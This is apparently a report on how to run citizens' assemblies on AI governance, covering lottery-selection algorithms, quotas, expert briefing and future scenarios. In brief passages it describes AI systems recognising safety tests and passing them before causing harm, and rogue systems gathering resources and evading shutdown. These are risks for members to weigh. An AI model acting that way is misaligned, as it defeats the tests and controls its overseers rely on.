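The last is the cheapest, and a government could still do it tomorrow. Landemore's plan of August 2026 takes the three in the middle and arranges them by speed. Because there may not be time to begin with meetings in person, the plan starts with whatever can happen at once:

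1. **AI models consult their users.** ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, and Google's and Meta's chatbots have about as many. The companies would ask these people what they want AI to do, what it should never do and who should govern it. Within months, models would turn the answers into an interim draft. They could report results by region, so that a Western emphasis on privacy and an African or Indian emphasis on development both remain visible.
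2. **People deliberate online.** Participants from around the world talk to each other in real time, with AI facilitators. They test the draft, correct the reasons that the models gave for it and replace the parts that don't survive.
3. **Assemblies take over.** Countries and regions hold their own citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible. A global assembly, which Landemore thinks the United Nations should convene, then ratifies, amends or replaces the earlier text.

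The result would be a global "constitution" for AI that no court could enforce. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments regularly break but face some consequences for breaking. Governments that refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research or to favourable deals on chips.

Landemore acknowledges weaknesses in the first tier. The users of a few chatbots may not represent humanity, so a document based on their answers would have "limited legitimacy". The models are also biased. The Economist compared 25 of them with a survey of values in 88 countries and found that their answers were often more extreme than the average respondent's. Some models' answers were more secular or individualist than those of any society on Earth, and the models tended to flatten moral differences between cultures. It would also be hard to see how a model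 had turned millions of answers into one draft. Landemore suggests having several models debate, which would at least leave a record of the positions they dropped, but concedes that a few companies would still control all the models.

Landemore's defence is that early democratic constitutions excluded women, and later generations corrected them instead of throwing them out. That is true, but parliaments and courts had the power to make those corrections, and it still took generations. The later tiers of assemblies would depend on money and official backing that no government has promised. If companies adopted the interim draft and the assemblies never met, the final text would come from the least representative tier.

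A smaller change would remove much of this danger. The first tier could map what people disagree about and leave the drafting to people who have met. The process would still be fast, and the assemblies would start from questions instead of a model's draft. Any question about the pace of AI should wait for people chosen by lottery, because users' views on it differ so much from everyone else's.

### The two-stage lottery

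How organisers choose whom to invite by letter depends on the country's records. In Germany, municipalities hold the population registers, so organisers have to select municipalities first and then residents within them. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) describes 42 draws, one for each combination of federal state and municipality size.

The people who accept make up the pool of volunteers. This pool leans towards older and better-educated people, so the organisers set quotas, and the second stage is a random draw that has to meet them. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 100-member assembly for Wisconsin, which might need 40 to 44 Democrats, 40 to 44 Republicans and 12 to 20 undecided voters, and also 30 to 36 people with a college degree.

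The organisers of a 100-seat assembly on AI might send 20,000 letters and get 800 volunteers. Suppose people who left school early make up 10% of the population but only 5% of the volunteers, which is 40 people. Their quota is 10 seats.

- Each volunteer from the group has, on average, a 10/40 = 25% chance of a seat.
- The other 760 volunteers share 90 seats, so each has a 90/760 ≈ 12% chance.

If the letters went out evenly, 2,000 reached the group and 18,000 reached everyone else. Each letter therefore had a 1 in 200 chance of leading to a seat (10 in 2,000 for the group and 90 in 18,000 for everyone else). Although the quota looks unfair to the 760, it restores the seats that the group would have lost through its low response rate.

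### How an algorithm fills the seats

No algorithm can close the gap between 25% and 12% while that quota stands. If the organisers allowed nine to eleven seats for the group instead of exactly ten, they could lower its volunteers' average chance only to 22.5%. However, an algorithm can control how the chances are spread within the group. An average of 25% could mean 25% for each of the 40, or a guaranteed seat for ten of them and no chance for the other 30.

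Real lotteries have several quotas that overlap. For a panel *P* of *k* people to be valid, every group *g* with a quota must satisfy

lower limit(*g*) ≤ number of members of *P* in *g* ≤ upper limit(*g*)

A volunteer's chance of selection is the sum of the probabilities of the valid panels that include that person. Across the pool, these chances add up to *k*, the number of seats on the panel, so raising one person's chance means lowering somebody else's. Even finding a single valid panel can be a very hard computing problem.

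Older software picked members one at a time, choosing at random among the people who seemed unlikely to break a quota later. This usually produced a valid panel, but it gave some volunteers almost no chance of selection. In one British lottery, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 seats, so an equal chance would have been 6.4% each. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021) estimated in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* that the unluckiest volunteer had at most a 0.03% chance.

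Their replacement, Leximin, makes the lowest chance as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. It works roughly like this:

1. Find a few valid panels.
2. Work out the odds of drawing each panel that would treat the unluckiest volunteers best.
3. Search for another valid panel that would improve those odds, usually one with people whom the earlier panels left out.
4. Add it and repeat until no new panel helps. Then draw one panel at random, using the final odds.

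In the British lottery, Leximin raised the lowest chance of selection to 2.6%. Across the ten lotteries that Flanigan and colleagues tested, the lowest chance under Leximin was between 26% and 65% of what each person would have had if all chances were equal.

Leximin sets no upper limit on a person's chance of selection, and this rewards lying. Somebody who guesses which kinds of people are scarce can claim to be one of them, and the algorithm may then raise that person's chance close to 100%. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) describes this problem. An algorithm called Goldilocks is designed to avoid it by limiting both very low and very high chances, but quotas can still make very high chances unavoidable. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) compared four algorithms on 47 real lotteries. In at least half of the lotteries, somebody was certain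 or almost certain of a seat under all four.

De Azevedo and Gölz propose a different goal, making every valid panel equally likely. The idea is easy to explain to a sceptical public: organisers draw 100 names, check the quotas, and start again if the panel breaks one. Doing that literally would take far too long, so their program uses a shortcut with the same result. It produced a panel in 78 of 86 real lotteries, and the other eight all had quotas on at least eight traits.

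Their approach is less fair to the unluckiest volunteers, whose chance of selection averaged 3.4%, compared with 8.0% under Leximin. But it does better on traits without a quota. When de Azevedo and Gölz removed one quota at a time, their panels were more likely to meet it anyway. Leximin and Goldilocks often had no chance of meeting it, because they choose from a fairly short list of panels. This matters for an assembly on AI because nobody knows which traits will divide people over a technology that doesn't exist yet. A combined version keeps Leximin's chances for each volunteer and makes everything else as random as possible, though it finished in only 48 of the 86 cases. It would be the one to try first, with Goldilocks as the fallback.

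Organisers don't need a mathematician on staff to use these selection algorithms, which the developers offer free on a website, Panelot. According to *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026), people used it to draw 1,071 assemblies in 2024 and 2025. Some of those were presumably trial runs, since the OECD had counted only 733 assemblies and similar processes in almost four decades. Organisers can also publish a numbered list of, say, 1,000 valid panels and pick one in public with a lottery machine. They should do this for assemblies on AI, because both companies and campaigners will have reasons to suspect that the selection was rigged.

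### What a larger assembly buys

Suppose 5% of the population believes that nobody should ever build AI more capable than people. The chance that a random group of *n* people includes no one with this view is 0.95 to the power *n*, which is about 13% for 40 people and about 0.6% for 100.

Someone who is alone in holding a view may well keep quiet, so an assembly should include at least two people who hold it. If 5% of people hold a view, the chance of having fewer than two of them is about 40% in a group of 40 and about 4% in a group of 100. This is the main reason to prefer about 100 members to 40 when an assembly has to consider unusual futures. Going from 100 to 150 lowers the chance by only a few more percentage points, while each extra member needs a meal, a hotel room and a place at a facilitated table. Even a group of 100 has a 37% chance of missing a view that 1% of people hold, so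 the organisers should invite someone who holds it as a witness.

Adding members does less to make votes precise. With 100 randomly chosen people, the margin of error on an even split is about ten percentage points either way, so a vote of 55 to 45 is weak evidence of which side would win if the whole country went through the same process.

### Attitudes to AI

These calculations assume that people with a minority view volunteer as readily as everyone else. If they are half as likely to volunteer, the chance that a group of 100 includes none of them rises from 0.6% to about 7%. Quotas for age and education would help only if the view were correlated with age or education.

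Anthropic found that Americans' views on AI seldom divided along lines of party, region or education. Job losses worried 67% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans, a much smaller gap than the one between people who used AI daily at work and people who never did. An assembly could therefore match the census and still consist mostly of AI enthusiasts.

Organisers have stratified by attitude before. Democracy International lists attitude to the EU (positive, negative or neutral) among the six criteria used for the EU's budget panel. Involve says British assemblies sometimes stratify by views on climate change.

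There are good reasons to hesitate before setting a quota for attitudes to AI. Attitudes are less stable than traits such as age, and the assembly exists partly to change them. Nobody can verify them, so if the organisers announce that they are short of people who distrust AI, an enthusiast can claim to distrust it, and Leximin would raise that person's chance of selection. Each additional quota also leaves fewer valid panels and makes volunteers' chances more unequal. Finally, the organisers need a reliable figure for the whole population to set the quota. Anthropic's survey dates from late 2025 and covers only people who are online, and a company with so much at stake shouldn't supply the benchmark for an assembly that might regulate it.

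How often people use AI is a better basis for a quota. People can report their use without working out what they think about AI, and it is related to their worries. If the heaviest users are 6% of the population but three times as likely as other people to volunteer, they would take about 16 of 100 seats without a quota. It is also worth adding one question about attitude, copied word for word from a recent national survey. The limits on seats for each answer should be wide, and organisers shouldn't hint publicly at which answers are scarce. Facilitators shouldn't know how anyone answered, because members they have labelled sceptics may find it harder to change sides.

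Quotas can't remove all self-selection. In the worked example, 19,200 of the 20,000 letters produced no volunteer. The quota for people who left school early relies on the 40 who volunteered resembling the 1,960 who didn't, but somebody willing to spend four weekends discussing AI is probably more curious, more confident or less busy than their neighbours. Payment and childcare reduce the difference. A reply card with two or three questions for people who decline would help to measure what remains, and the organisers could publish the comparison alongside the assembly's report.

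### Alternates

The assembly can also become unbalanced after the draw, because months often pass before the first meeting and some members never turn up. Assos and colleagues looked at 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada and found that young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people without permanent housing and those with the least education dropped out most. Many of these are groups the quotas were meant to include. If three of the ten early school-leavers in the example don't turn up, their share of the assembly drops from 10% to about 7%.

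Organisers choose alternates to replace members who drop out. Some draw a whole second panel and pay its members to attend the first day. Others start with a few extra people from groups in which they expect dropouts. Assos and colleagues use data from past assemblies to estimate how likely each member is to drop out. They then simulate 300 possible sets of dropouts and choose the alternates who would best restore the quotas across all of them. When the estimates were exactly right, having half as many alternates as members worked as well as being able to draw replacements from the entire pool.

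In practice, estimates of who will drop out are rougher. A version that treated everyone as equally likely to drop out did best in two of three American assemblies when tested on the dropouts that occurred. An organiser without good records can use that version and still expect to beat the usual methods. But both this version and the one that uses individual estimates pick the alternates without any randomness, so some volunteers get a seat by calculation instead of by lot.

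*Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth, 2025) presents an algorithm for selecting a panel that should stay balanced if members drop out, even if many do so at once, as when a storm stops the trains. It also lets organisers set a minimum and maximum chance of selection for each volunteer. In the paper's tests, guarding against much worse dropouts than actually occurred usually harmed the panel's balance more than guarding too little.

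## Briefing members when experts disagree

A well-balanced assembly chosen by lottery can still go wrong if all its witnesses belong to the same school of thought. On many subjects, organisers can reduce this risk by asking a few respected experts to summarise what is known. But respected experts on advanced AI would write very different summaries, so members need to learn which experts disagree with each other, about what, and why.

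### Choosing the witnesses

DemocracyNext's *Before the Assembly* gives the job of briefing members to a "content group" of experts and stakeholders with different views, whose names are public. The group draws up the list of witnesses and writes a plain-language information kit of 50 to 200 pages. The group should map the disagreements before it discusses whom to invite, or it will probably choose people it already knows.

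A questionnaire can help map where experts disagree. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey of 111 AI experts, divided into safety researchers, academics and people in industry. The survey covered their beliefs about the risks, their familiarity with safety research and how particular arguments affected their views. A content group could send a shorter version to 50 possible witnesses. The questions about familiarity are worth keeping, because someone who has studied and rejected an argument is a better witness against it than someone who has never come across it.

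Members should hear from at least two witnesses on each major disagreement. DemocracyNext recommends giving every witness the same amount of time, which is fair to the witnesses but can mislead the members. If nine experts in ten hold one view, a single speaker on each side makes expert opinion look evenly split. The chair should say roughly how common each view is among experts, and where that estimate comes from.

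Many of the best-informed witnesses on AI work for AI companies or own shares in them. Declaring those interests in a line in the programme may not achieve much. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (Van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with just over 100 people in each. Participants read 16 short news stories in which a scientist made a claim that someone else disputed. In all three experiments, they trusted the scientist more when the critic came from the wrong field. A critic's vested interest, such as a job with a maker of weight-loss pills, made some difference to students but little to the two samples from outside the university. The stories mentioned these interests only in passing, so a chair who explains that a witness's employer would lose money under a licensing system may well have more effect.

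Members should also be able to call their own witnesses, but people who are new to a subject don't know who is missing. The content group can help by showing members its map, including the views it had no room for, and letting them choose from those. The RSA, a British charity, adds that the wider public can nominate speakers and submit evidence.

Finally, the organisers should publish the briefing papers, the submissions and recordings of the witnesses, leaving out only details that would help somebody cause harm. Ideally they should do this before each weekend, so that outsiders can point out missing arguments while members can still consider them.

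### Joint notes

Before opposing witnesses speak, the organisers should ask them to write a joint note of a page or two. English civil courts can require the same of opposing experts, who list what they agree on, what they disagree on, and their reasons. A note by two invented witnesses might read:

> We agree that AI already helps researchers write code and check results, but we disagree about how much faster research would go if AI did all of it. Smith expects it to go ten times as fast, because researchers lack good ideas. Jones expects it to go perhaps twice as fast, because most ideas have to wait for computer time. If a company doubled its rate of discovery without buying more chips, Jones would move towards Smith's view. If it automated all its research and its rate of discovery barely changed, Smith would move towards Jones's.

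Writing the note forces both witnesses to discuss the same event, which forecasters often fail to do. It also means members don't have to work out during a live debate whether the witnesses disagree about facts or are using a word differently. The last two sentences are the most useful because they show members what evidence would settle the matter.

Some indirect evidence supports joint notes. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review, describes research on a possible link between aluminium and Alzheimer's disease. Experts who split into two camps tended to lose credibility, compared with experts who all agreed that the link was uncertain. A joint note brings divided experts closer to that kind of agreement, though the research didn't involve joint notes.

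Witnesses may compromise on their views to be polite. Organisers should forbid this, partly because too much agreement can put people off. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025) describes a study in which greater agreement among experts raised support for a policy among people who trusted scientists but lowered it among people who distrusted them, possibly because the agreement looked like collusion.

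### Collecting the views of many experts

A joint note works for two or three people. To collect the judgement of twenty, organisers can use structured expert elicitation:

1. Each expert privately answers a precise question with a number or a range, and gives reasons.
2. A facilitator shows the group all the answers without names, and the experts discuss why they differ.
3. Each expert privately answers again.

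Privacy in the first step stops a famous professor's number from pulling the others towards it. In the last step, it lets people change their minds without losing face.

Suppose five experts estimate the chance that AI will do most of the work of accountants by 2032. Their first answers are 10%, 15%, 40%, 80% and 90%. During the discussion, they find that the two experts with the highest answers were estimating whether AI *could* do the work, while the other three were estimating whether firms *would* let it. The facilitator then asks all five whether AI could do the work, and their new answers are 20%, 60%, 75%, 85% and 90%. Much of the original spread came from a badly worded question. The remaining gap between 20% and the rest is a real disagreement, which the average of 66% would hide. The organisers should show members all five answers and invite the expert who said 20% to explain.

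The Delphi method does much the same in writing. Experts fill in a series of anonymous questionnaires and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds, usually to reach a consensus or a forecast. The Policy Delphi, which Murray Turoff proposed in 1970, is designed instead to bring out disagreement, with the full range of policy options and the assumptions behind them. It therefore suits a content group that needs to map where experts disagree.

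In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) report on a Policy Delphi they ran on European AI governance. In April 2024 they invited 203 academics, officials, think-tank staff and people from industry. Twenty-two answered the first questionnaire and 19 answered the second, seven of them new, for a total of 29 participants. In the first round, participants rated statements about the future from 1 to 5 for how likely each was and again for how desirable.

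The ratings for desirability and probability often differed. New ways for citizens to take part in governing AI in the EU, such as citizen panels, scored 4.14 for desirability but only 2.82 for probability. Strong global institutions for AI by the end of the decade scored 4.38 and 2.91. When the experts had to rank five priorities for AI governance, citizen participation came last, though by a small margin. Their comments suggest this was partly because many wanted organisers to choose carefully where citizens would have a say, to avoid token participation, and one thought it more important to define the mechanisms that participation would feed into.

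This is encouraging for anyone who wants to hold an assembly, but it is weak evidence. Only about one in nine invitees answered the first questionnaire, and three of the 29 came from industry. People who complete a long questionnaire on AI governance may also be keener on participation than people who ignore it. A belief that citizens should have a say doesn't show that an assembly would reach good conclusions.

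The study asked experts about probability and desirability separately, so they could say that something was likely without seeming to approve of it. An assembly's organisers should do the same. Members need the experts' views on what is likely, but the desirability scores reflect the experts' values, so it makes sense to hold those scores back until members have discussed their own values.

Organisers should also show members how the answers were spread, because a consensus label can hide differences of opinion. Ojanen and colleagues recorded "high" consensus on whether safety concerns would soon lead to severe restrictions on larger AI models, but the 82% behind that label combined 41% who thought it unlikely with 41% who were neutral. The researchers also didn't ask anyone to revise first-round answers, partly because some participants had joined after that round. A content group with time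 for a third round could send the main disagreements back to the experts and ask what would change their minds.

### How to show a timeline

Members will want to know when human-level AI is coming. The honest answer is a set of ranges from several forecasters, all for the same event, with each forecaster's record beside them. Here is how a card might look for "AI that can do any job a person can do from home", with invented figures:

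| Forecaster | 1 in 10 chance by | Even chance by | 9 in 10 chance by | Earlier forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company scientist | 2027 | 2029 | 2036 | 6 checked: 4 came true later than forecast |
| Independent forecaster | 2028 | 2033 | 2060 | 10 checked: 7 fell within the range |
| Economist | 2029 | 2041 | After 2100 | 5 checked: 3 came true earlier than forecast |

Members can draw two conclusions from the card without choosing between the forecasters or averaging their forecasts. All three see at least a 1 in 10 chance that this kind of AI arrives before 2030, so a plan that can't start until 2032 is risky. Each also sees at least a 1 in 10 chance that it hasn't arrived by 2036, so members should be wary of any emergency measure that would do serious harm if it stayed in force for ten years.

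Members should treat the last column with some caution, because five or ten past forecasts are too few to rank people by, and a good record of forecasting what AI can do is little evidence that someone can forecast its effects on jobs. If a witness refuses to give a range because no sound basis for one exists, the card should record the refusal and the reason. Leaving the witness out would make the experts look more confident than they are. The organisers should date each card and check it with the forecasters before every weekend.

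An experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang suggests that a near date would not frighten members into drastic recommendations. According to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), they randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to cause job losses, with a date of 2026, 2030 or 2060, and the fourth read no forecast. Earlier dates generally didn't raise concern about job losses, or support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Reading any forecast raised concern somewhat, but did not change which policies people preferred.

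Of the dates taken individually, only 2060 made people significantly more worried about losing their jobs. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports the researchers' suggestion that people found the distant date more believable. If so, a single near date may fail to convince people. But the survey took place in March 2024, and people may find an early date more credible now. Respondents also only read a paragraph, which is very different from questioning a forecaster for an hour, as assembly members might.

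### How people react to stated uncertainty

Witnesses may hesitate to admit uncertainty because they fear losing the audience's trust. Experiments suggest that the wording matters more than the admission. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020). In the first, participants read a figure about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only the figure, while others also saw a range, such as "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000", or a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

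Researchers measure such effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary, and usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. Across the four experiments, adding a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15, and the vague sentence lowered it by 0.55. The range had almost no effect on trust in the source, while the sentence lowered it by 0.21. The team also ran a test on the live BBC News website with 1,531 readers. Some read that unemployment had risen to "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". These readers noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and the statisticians as much as the other readers did.

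Those figures all described the past or present, so in principle they could have been measured better. Forecasts might be different. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) tested this with 2,309 people in Britain during the COVID-19 pandemic. Some participants read an estimate of average daily deaths in the past week (555), with or without a range of 439 to 698. Others read a projection for the coming week (591), with or without a range of 371 to 1,081. The ranges didn't significantly reduce trust in either number, even though the projection's range was very wide. A vague sentence about the uncertainty reduced trust in the numbers, but not in the people who produced them. The projection looked only a week ahead, so the result may not carry over to forecasts about AI in the 2030s.

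Later work also generally finds that admitting uncertainty does little harm to trust in the speaker. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), a statistical summary of 28 studies, found no overall effect on trust in the source, and 23 of the studies found no effect in either direction. Most of the studies used made-up situations with no real speaker.

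Disagreement between experts is harder to present than a range from one expert. Gretton and Mastroianni conclude that audiences often react badly to it. In one study they describe, conflicting messages about whether red meat causes cancer reduced people's trust in scientists, especially when the researchers disagreed or the evidence conflicted. The typical effect may be small. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combined 43 articles and estimated the effect of expert disagreement on people's attitudes at −0.12.

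Warning people in advance that expert advice may change seems to help preserve trust. Gretton and Mastroianni report that changes in COVID-19 guidance damaged experts' credibility less when people had already read that such changes were to be expected and were a sign of scientific progress. They also describe the trial in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, in which people first read either a confident or an uncertain announcement about a vaccine. When the vaccine turned out to work less well than stated, trust in the government's representative fell less among those who had read the uncertain version. An assembly on AI should therefore open with a short talk that explains why the experts disagree and warns that some forecasts will probably change before the final vote.

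Nearly all this research measures trust, and more trust is not always better. If a witness's forecast could be wrong by 20 years, members ought to rely on it less than on a census figure. Ranges are worth giving because members can see from them how much to rely on a number, and witnesses seem to lose little trust by being honest about their uncertainty.

### Values first or briefing first

Even a balanced set of witnesses can influence what members think the question is about. Ojanen and colleagues asked their experts to choose up to three major risks that AI poses to democratic societies. Twelve of the 22 chose the concentration of power in AI companies, seven chose job losses and inequality, and five chose the safety of advanced systems. A briefing planned by those experts might well start with company power. Ordinary people might have started with something else, such as job losses, a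 common worry in Anthropic's survey of Americans.

Some designs therefore ask for members' values first. DemocracyNext's *during the assembly* has members agree on the values that will guide their decisions before they hear the evidence. The Odyssean Institute, which wants to combine assemblies with expert forecasting and modelling, would have the public deliberate alone at the start so that the experts' findings don't shape their initial concerns too much. This argument is plausible, but the institute doesn't cite a trial that compares this order with the reverse.

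There are reasonable objections. People who know little about AI may base their values on films or on one bad experience with a chatbot. They may settle for words like "safety" and "fairness", which rule nothing out. Once they have announced a position in front of 99 others, they may defend it when they should be learning. Some concerns also occur to people only once they know the facts. For example, somebody who has never heard that an AI system can behave differently during a test is unlikely to list honesty in tests as a priority. And everybody arrives with preconceptions, because companies, campaigners and newspapers have been framing the subject for years.

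It seems best for members to set out their values before the expert briefing and revise them afterwards. They could spend the first morning writing down privately what they would most want to protect and what they would give up for it. Concrete cases help, such as whether they would accept a worse hospital service in return for a human doctor. The organisers keep these notes, and after the briefing members revise them and say what changed their minds. This takes half a day and gives the assembly a record of how the experts affected it. If 60 members arrived worried about jobs and only five mention jobs afterwards, the facilitators should find out whether the evidence reassured them or the programme drew their attention to other subjects.

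The order of the sessions won't protect members from a model they can't check. A reader of the Odyssean Institute's proposal objected that its statistical methods may be too sophisticated for ordinary people to check, so whoever controls the modelling could quietly control the result. The reader suggested bringing in several expert teams, or letting the assembly oversee the modelling. Using several teams is more practical, because members who can't audit the code can still ask two teams why their answers differ. Each team also has a good reason to point out the other's weak assumptions.

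### Signs that the briefing has failed

The clearest sign that members have deferred to one expert is a set of draft recommendations that repeats one witness's advice. Facilitators can check for this by marking where each proposal came from. A match doesn't prove that deliberation failed, since the witness may have been right. The review board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, also ended up close to the scientists' advice. It is more worrying if members can't say which alternatives they considered and why they rejected them.

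Another sign is that members can't state the view they oppose. Before drafting begins, each member could write three or four sentences making the best case for the other side. The witness who holds that view then reads a sample and says whether they recognise their view in it. If most members who favour a pause in AI development can only say that their opponents "want to make money", they haven't understood the opposing case, and the witness should come back.

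Smaller signs may appear earlier, such as members repeatedly quoting one date from a card that gave nine, or every request for another witness coming from the same table. If nobody requests another witness, it could mean that the programme was excellent, but more often it suggests that members didn't feel entitled to ask. A short anonymous questionnaire at the end of each weekend about which view got too little time would catch much of this in time to correct it the next weekend.

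## Building scenarios of how AI could develop

After a good briefing, members know what the experts disagree about but still can't tell which expert is right. Scenarios let them ask what they would want the government to have done in each of several futures, without having to choose a forecast.

### Predictive, exploratory and normative scenarios

People use the word "scenario" for three kinds of writing. A predictive scenario describes what its author expects, as when an economist projects next year's unemployment. An exploratory scenario is a coherent account of one way the future could go, and its author doesn't claim that it is likely or desirable. A normative scenario describes a future that people want, and is the starting point for backcasting.

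Futurists often picture possible futures as a cone that widens from the present. *Imagining Our AI Future to Inform Today's Policy Discussions* (Lee, 2025) describes using this cone in a workshop at Georgetown University. The cone contains possible, plausible, probable and preferable futures. Predictive scenarios belong in the narrow, probable part, while exploratory scenarios should spread across everything plausible. The preferable futures may lie in a part of the cone that nobody expects.

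Members who mistake an exploratory scenario for a prediction will spend their time arguing about whether it will happen. If they mistake it for a normative scenario, which describes a desirable future, they may suspect the organisers of promoting it. It helps to print at the top of every exploratory scenario that it is neither a prediction nor a recommendation.

The International Science Council's *A guide to anticipation* (2024) says that exploratory scenarios, unlike most Delphi exercises, should span diverging opinions. Its review of 79 publications on foresight found only one formal evaluation of a horizon scan, a related method of searching for emerging issues. Advice on building scenarios therefore rests mostly on practitioners' experience and common sense.

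### From a list of uncertainties to a set of futures

The content group that prepared the briefing can build an exploratory set of scenarios in five steps. Two published examples of such sets are the UK Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), which officials developed in 2023, and one from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank.

1. List the uncertainties. The British team consulted more than 70 experts and listed 27, from how well AI understands the physical world to how much conflict there is between countries.
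2. Keep those that matter most and are least settled. The British team grouped its 27 into five. The Centre started with 25 and kept nine, mainly by dropping those that were causes or consequences of others.
3. Combine them. If each uncertainty can turn out in two ways, *n* uncertainties give 2 to the power *n* combinations, so the British five gave 32 and the Centre's nine gave 512.
4. Discard combinations that contradict themselves. An American company can't be a year ahead of all its rivals, for example, if the best American developer is only six months ahead of the best Chinese one.
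5. Write up the remaining futures, or a varied selection of them, at equal length and with equally vivid detail.

An assembly's organisers should be stricter about the fourth step than either team was. The British team cut its 32 combinations to 13 by removing the implausible ones, and experts then voted for the five they found most varied and informative. The Centre also discarded combinations it judged irrelevant to policymakers. It left out futures in which anyone can download powerful AI and no large-scale misuse follows, though it said this was not because they were unlikely. That may be reasonable in a paper about risks, but in an assembly it would hide the best argument for open models from the people deciding whether to restrict them.

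In the second step, the Centre dropped job losses because they depend largely on how autonomously AI can work. The reasoning is sound, but many members will care more about jobs than about the factors that drive them, so every write-up should describe what happens to jobs.

The write-ups should leave out any new policy from the commissioning body. Both British sets do this so that officials can test their own ideas against each future. If a scenario already contained a successful licensing law, members would have little reason to discuss whether to recommend one.

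### Four futures from two uncertainties

Suppose the content group chooses two uncertainties: how fast AI's capabilities grow, and how many organisations control the best systems. It sets the scenarios in 2035 and defines the two extremes of each uncertainty. If capabilities grow slowly, AI still needs people for long, open-ended work, and if they grow fast, it outperforms experts at nearly all mental work. At one extreme of control, three companies control the best systems, and at the other, thousands of organisations run them because anyone can download them.

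The two uncertainties aren't quite independent, so the group should check how they affect each other before writing the scenarios. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which replaced the 2023 set, includes notes on how its uncertainties interact. Fast progress tends to concentrate control because it requires vast amounts of data and computing power, while slow progress gives smaller developers time to catch up.

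It would be a mistake to discard the two less natural combinations on those grounds. Gains could be slow and control concentrated if chips were so scarce that only three companies could get them. Gains could be fast and control widespread if downloadable models stayed close behind the leaders, and the British report puts the gap at about three months. Neither future contradicts itself, so all four survive. Here they are, from the point of view of Maria, who does the accounts for a hospital:

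- Slow gains, few owners. Maria checks invoices that an AI system prepares, and still negotiates with suppliers herself. The hospital rents the system from one of three companies. The company repairs faults overnight, and patients' data has never leaked. The rent has doubled in four years, and the hospital can't switch without losing its records.
- Slow gains, many owners. Maria checks invoices that an AI system prepares, and still negotiates with suppliers herself. The hospital runs a free system that a local firm has adapted. It costs almost nothing, and the staff can change it as they like. Criminals use the same systems, and forged invoices arrive every day.
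- Fast gains, few owners. An AI system runs the accounts, and Maria has retrained as a carer on lower pay. The hospital rents the system from one of three companies. The same system found the drug that cured Maria's brother. The three companies earn most of the world's profits, and ministers rarely refuse them anything.
- Fast gains, many owners. An AI system runs the accounts, and Maria has retrained as a carer on lower pay. The hospital runs a free system that a local firm has adapted. One like it found the drug that cured Maria's brother. A gang used another to cut off the region's power for nine days.

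Each sketch is about 50 words long, features the same person, and includes something to like and something to fear. In a real set, each future would take a page or two but should follow the same pattern. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) similarly describes four futures for 2030, based on trends in AI and talent, for people who plan company strategy.

When uncertainties aren't crossed in this way, each scenario tends to combine features that could vary separately. Kyosovska and Crichton-Miller (2026) report on an exercise by the think tank CEPS that produced two futures for Europe in 2045. One was globally coordinated, market-driven, fast and highly automated. The other was fragmented, led by governments, slower and centred on people. Neither future suits someone who wants fast progress led by governments, or slow progress with global coordination.

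### What a third uncertainty adds and costs

Maria's four futures leave out whether AI systems do what their operators intend. Adding this would change what members recommend. Suppose members want companies to pass a safety test before releasing a system. In the future where AI improves quickly and few companies own it, the test could give the government some hold over three very powerful companies. But if the systems have goals of their own and can tell when they are being tested, they may pass and cause harm later. Members who had not read about this possibility would probably trust the test too much.

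The drawback is that the assembly must discuss eight futures instead of four. If a table needs 90 minutes for each, reading and discussion increase from six hours to 12, or about two of an average assembly's nine days. The number of pairs to compare increases from six to 28. The 2026 British set has six uncertainties, each scored from 1 to 5, which allows 15,625 combinations, and no assembly could discuss even a hundredth of them.

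AI could progress slowly and still escape control. In Open Frontier, one of the slow British scenarios, rogue systems gather resources and evade shutdown even though AI remains worse than skilled people at strategy. A better way to save time than discarding such futures is to keep four futures and, once members know them well, ask what would happen in each if the operators lost control. This takes perhaps 20 minutes per future and covers most of what the third uncertainty would add.

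### Existing AI scenario sets

Organisers can save work by starting from existing scenarios. *AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, April 2025) describes a race to superintelligence. *Europe 2031* (Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues, 2026) tells the story of a continent that reacts too slowly to AI. The Centre's five scenarios, published in July 2025, range from a plateau in AI progress to an intelligence explosion. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, presents four scenarios, from stalled to accelerated progress.

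| Set | Method | Runs to | Intended reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | Month-by-month story | Late 2027 | General readers |
| Europe 2031 | Story with a fictional central character | March 2031, with an epilogue in 2034 | European politicians and voters |
| Centre for Future Generations | Five scenarios from nine yes-or-no uncertainties | Early 2030s | Policymakers |
| UK government, 2023 | Five scenarios from five uncertainties | 2030 | Policymakers |
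| UK government, 2026 | Five scenarios from six uncertainties | 2030, with a short outlook to 2040 | Policymakers |
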